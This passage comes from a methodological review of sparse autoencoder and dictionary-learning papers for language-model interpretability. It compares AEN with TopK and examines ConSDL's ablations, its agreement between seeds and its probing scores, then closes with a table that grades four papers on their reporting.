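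$$\gamma \approx \frac{16 \times 2 \times \sqrt{0.9}}{3.4} \approx 9.$$

For 1,024 latents and $k = 16$, Simon and colleagues' formula predicts that about 95% of latents would be dead before training began. Subtracting the mean from the activations might therefore have prevented most of these deaths.

The claim that AEN has fewer redundant latents holds only in part. For each latent, the paper computes the highest absolute cosine similarity with any other latent. On Llama at an L0 of 32, the 90th percentile of these values was 0.143 for AEN and 0.313 for TopK. On Pythia at the same L0, the order was reversed, with 0.628 for AEN and 0.329 for TopK. AEN appears better on both models because the paper's tables mark higher values as better for Pythia but lower values as better for Llama. The most similar pair of latents was less alike in AEN on both models, but this comparison uses only one pair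 from each autoencoder.

The paper attributes AEN's wider use of its latents to a heavier penalty on busy latents, but this also conflicts with AEN's formula, which penalises busy latents less. The real reason may be the penalty on squares, which is smaller when similar latents share an activation. One latent with a value of 3 gives a sum of squares of 9, while two similar latents with values of 1.5 give 4.5. Sharing would keep more latents active and also make neighbouring latents more alike, as on Pythia.

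On this evidence, TopK is the better choice for work that puts the reconstruction back into the language model. This recommendation is based on explained variance, because the paper defines splice-in loss but reports no results for it. AEN might suit a search for rare concepts because more of its latents are available to represent them, but the paper doesn't test whether those latents track any concept. AEN also explains only 20% of the variance at an L0 of 32 on Llama. The most useful next experiment would train TopK with its auxiliary loss and run the same feature tests on TopK and AEN.

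### What fuller reporting allows

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConSDL, a method with no encoder. For each activation, an iterative algorithm searches for the latent values that minimise the error plus an L1 penalty. A refitting step then adjusts the values of the chosen latents without the penalty, to undo shrinkage. The training loss also has a term that discourages latents that fire together from having similar directions.

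The main claim for ConSDL is that it learns more similar dictionaries from different seeds than the baselines do, while reconstructing about as well. The experiments compare it with ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, Matching Pursuit and a variant called iSAE. They cover all seven methods on two vision models and two language models, at three widths and three L0s with three seeds each, for a total of 756 training runs. Each language-model SAE was trained on 500 million tokens.

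ConSDL's decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.84 between seeds, and the values of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six baselines. The score for directions is only 1.9% above the best baseline, Matching Pursuit, while the score for latent values is 13.3% above the best baseline on that measure. Choi and colleagues report the comparisons with both the average and the best baseline.

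They also removed parts of ConSDL to see what each contributes. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents.

| Version | L0 | Explained variance | Cosine between seeds | Duplicate latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 113 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| With refitting | 108 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 3,191 | 0 |
| With similarity term | 133 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 239 | 8,652 |
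| With both | 110 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Choi and colleagues describe these versions as matched at an L0 of about 128, but the measured values run from 108 to 133. Readers can tell from the table that this mismatch doesn't matter, because the version with the most active latents explains far less variance than the full method. Refitting accounts for nearly all of the gain in reconstruction. It also let Choi and colleagues cut the L1 penalty by at least half, which may partly explain why no latents died.

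The duplicate counts also matter, because a table with only the cosines between seeds would have made the worse dictionary look better. Refitting alone gives a higher cosine than the full method, but about a quarter of its latents are duplicates. The contrast is larger on the vision model CLIP, where the search alone scored 0.84 and the full method 0.78, but 9,270 of the 12,288 latents in the search-only version were duplicates.

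In sparse probing on 113 language tasks, with five latents per probe and an L0 of about 128, TopK scored 0.80 on both Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small. ConSDL scored 0.78 and 0.79, and Matching Pursuit scored 0.74 and 0.75. The standard deviations over seeds all round to 0.00, which makes it possible to judge small differences. Matching Pursuit is clearly worse on these tasks, and ConSDL's greater consistency doesn't lead to higher probing scores. On the two vision models, however, Matching Pursuit had the highest scores with five latents, so the language results don't show which variant is better in general.

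Choi and colleagues also show how to separate errors in the encoder from errors in the dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, kept each decoder fixed and searched for better latent values at the same L0 of 60. With 3,072 known features, the decoder directions nearly matched the true ones (average cosine 0.98), but the SAE explained only 81.2% of the variance. The search raised this to 92.0%, so more than half of the SAE's error came from the encoder. With about 9,000 features, the average cosine was 0.23 and the search raised explained variance only from 40.3% to 42.7%, so the dictionary was the main problem.

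It is less certain that agreement between seeds is a sign of correct features. Across Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, agreement between decoders correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. But the experiments varied in difficulty, and harder data lowers both measures, so the correlation could be much weaker among methods trained on the same data. ConSDL also needs more compute than an ordinary SAE because it runs a search for each activation, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

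### The four papers against the checks

| Check | Yao and colleagues | Bal | *Feature Starvation* | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Alignment not explained; no TopK baseline at the average $k$ | Measured; a 21% gap in one pair exaggerates TopK's lead | Measured; most gaps favour AEN, which still has more error | Measured; 108 to 133 in the Pythia ablation |
| Width | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal, at three widths |
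| Training data | Failed: 250,000 activations, about 122 updates | Amount not reported | About 205 million tokens for Pythia, 400 million for Llama | 500 million tokens for language models |
| Baseline tuning | $k$ or penalty varied; learning rates not reported | $k$ or penalty varied; learning rates not reported | Only $k$ varied for TopK | Training settings in an appendix |
| Dead latents | Not reported | Not reported | Reported, but TopK lacked its usual remedy | Reported, along with duplicates |
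| Seeds | Not reported | Three, but a later run gave very different recovery | Three for Pythia; not reported for Llama | Three |
| Tests beyond reconstruction | SAEBench; absorption compared with SAEs trained on far more data | Known features and whether their latents fire | No test of whether latents track concepts | Known features, sparse probing and agreement between seeds |
| What the evidence supports | AdaptiveK does well with very little training data | TopK beats L1 at an L0 of about 4; the comparison at 11 to 13 is uninformative | TopK reconstructs better; AEN often has fewer dead latents when neither has an auxiliary loss | ConSDL is more consistent between seeds on small models, with no general gain in probing |
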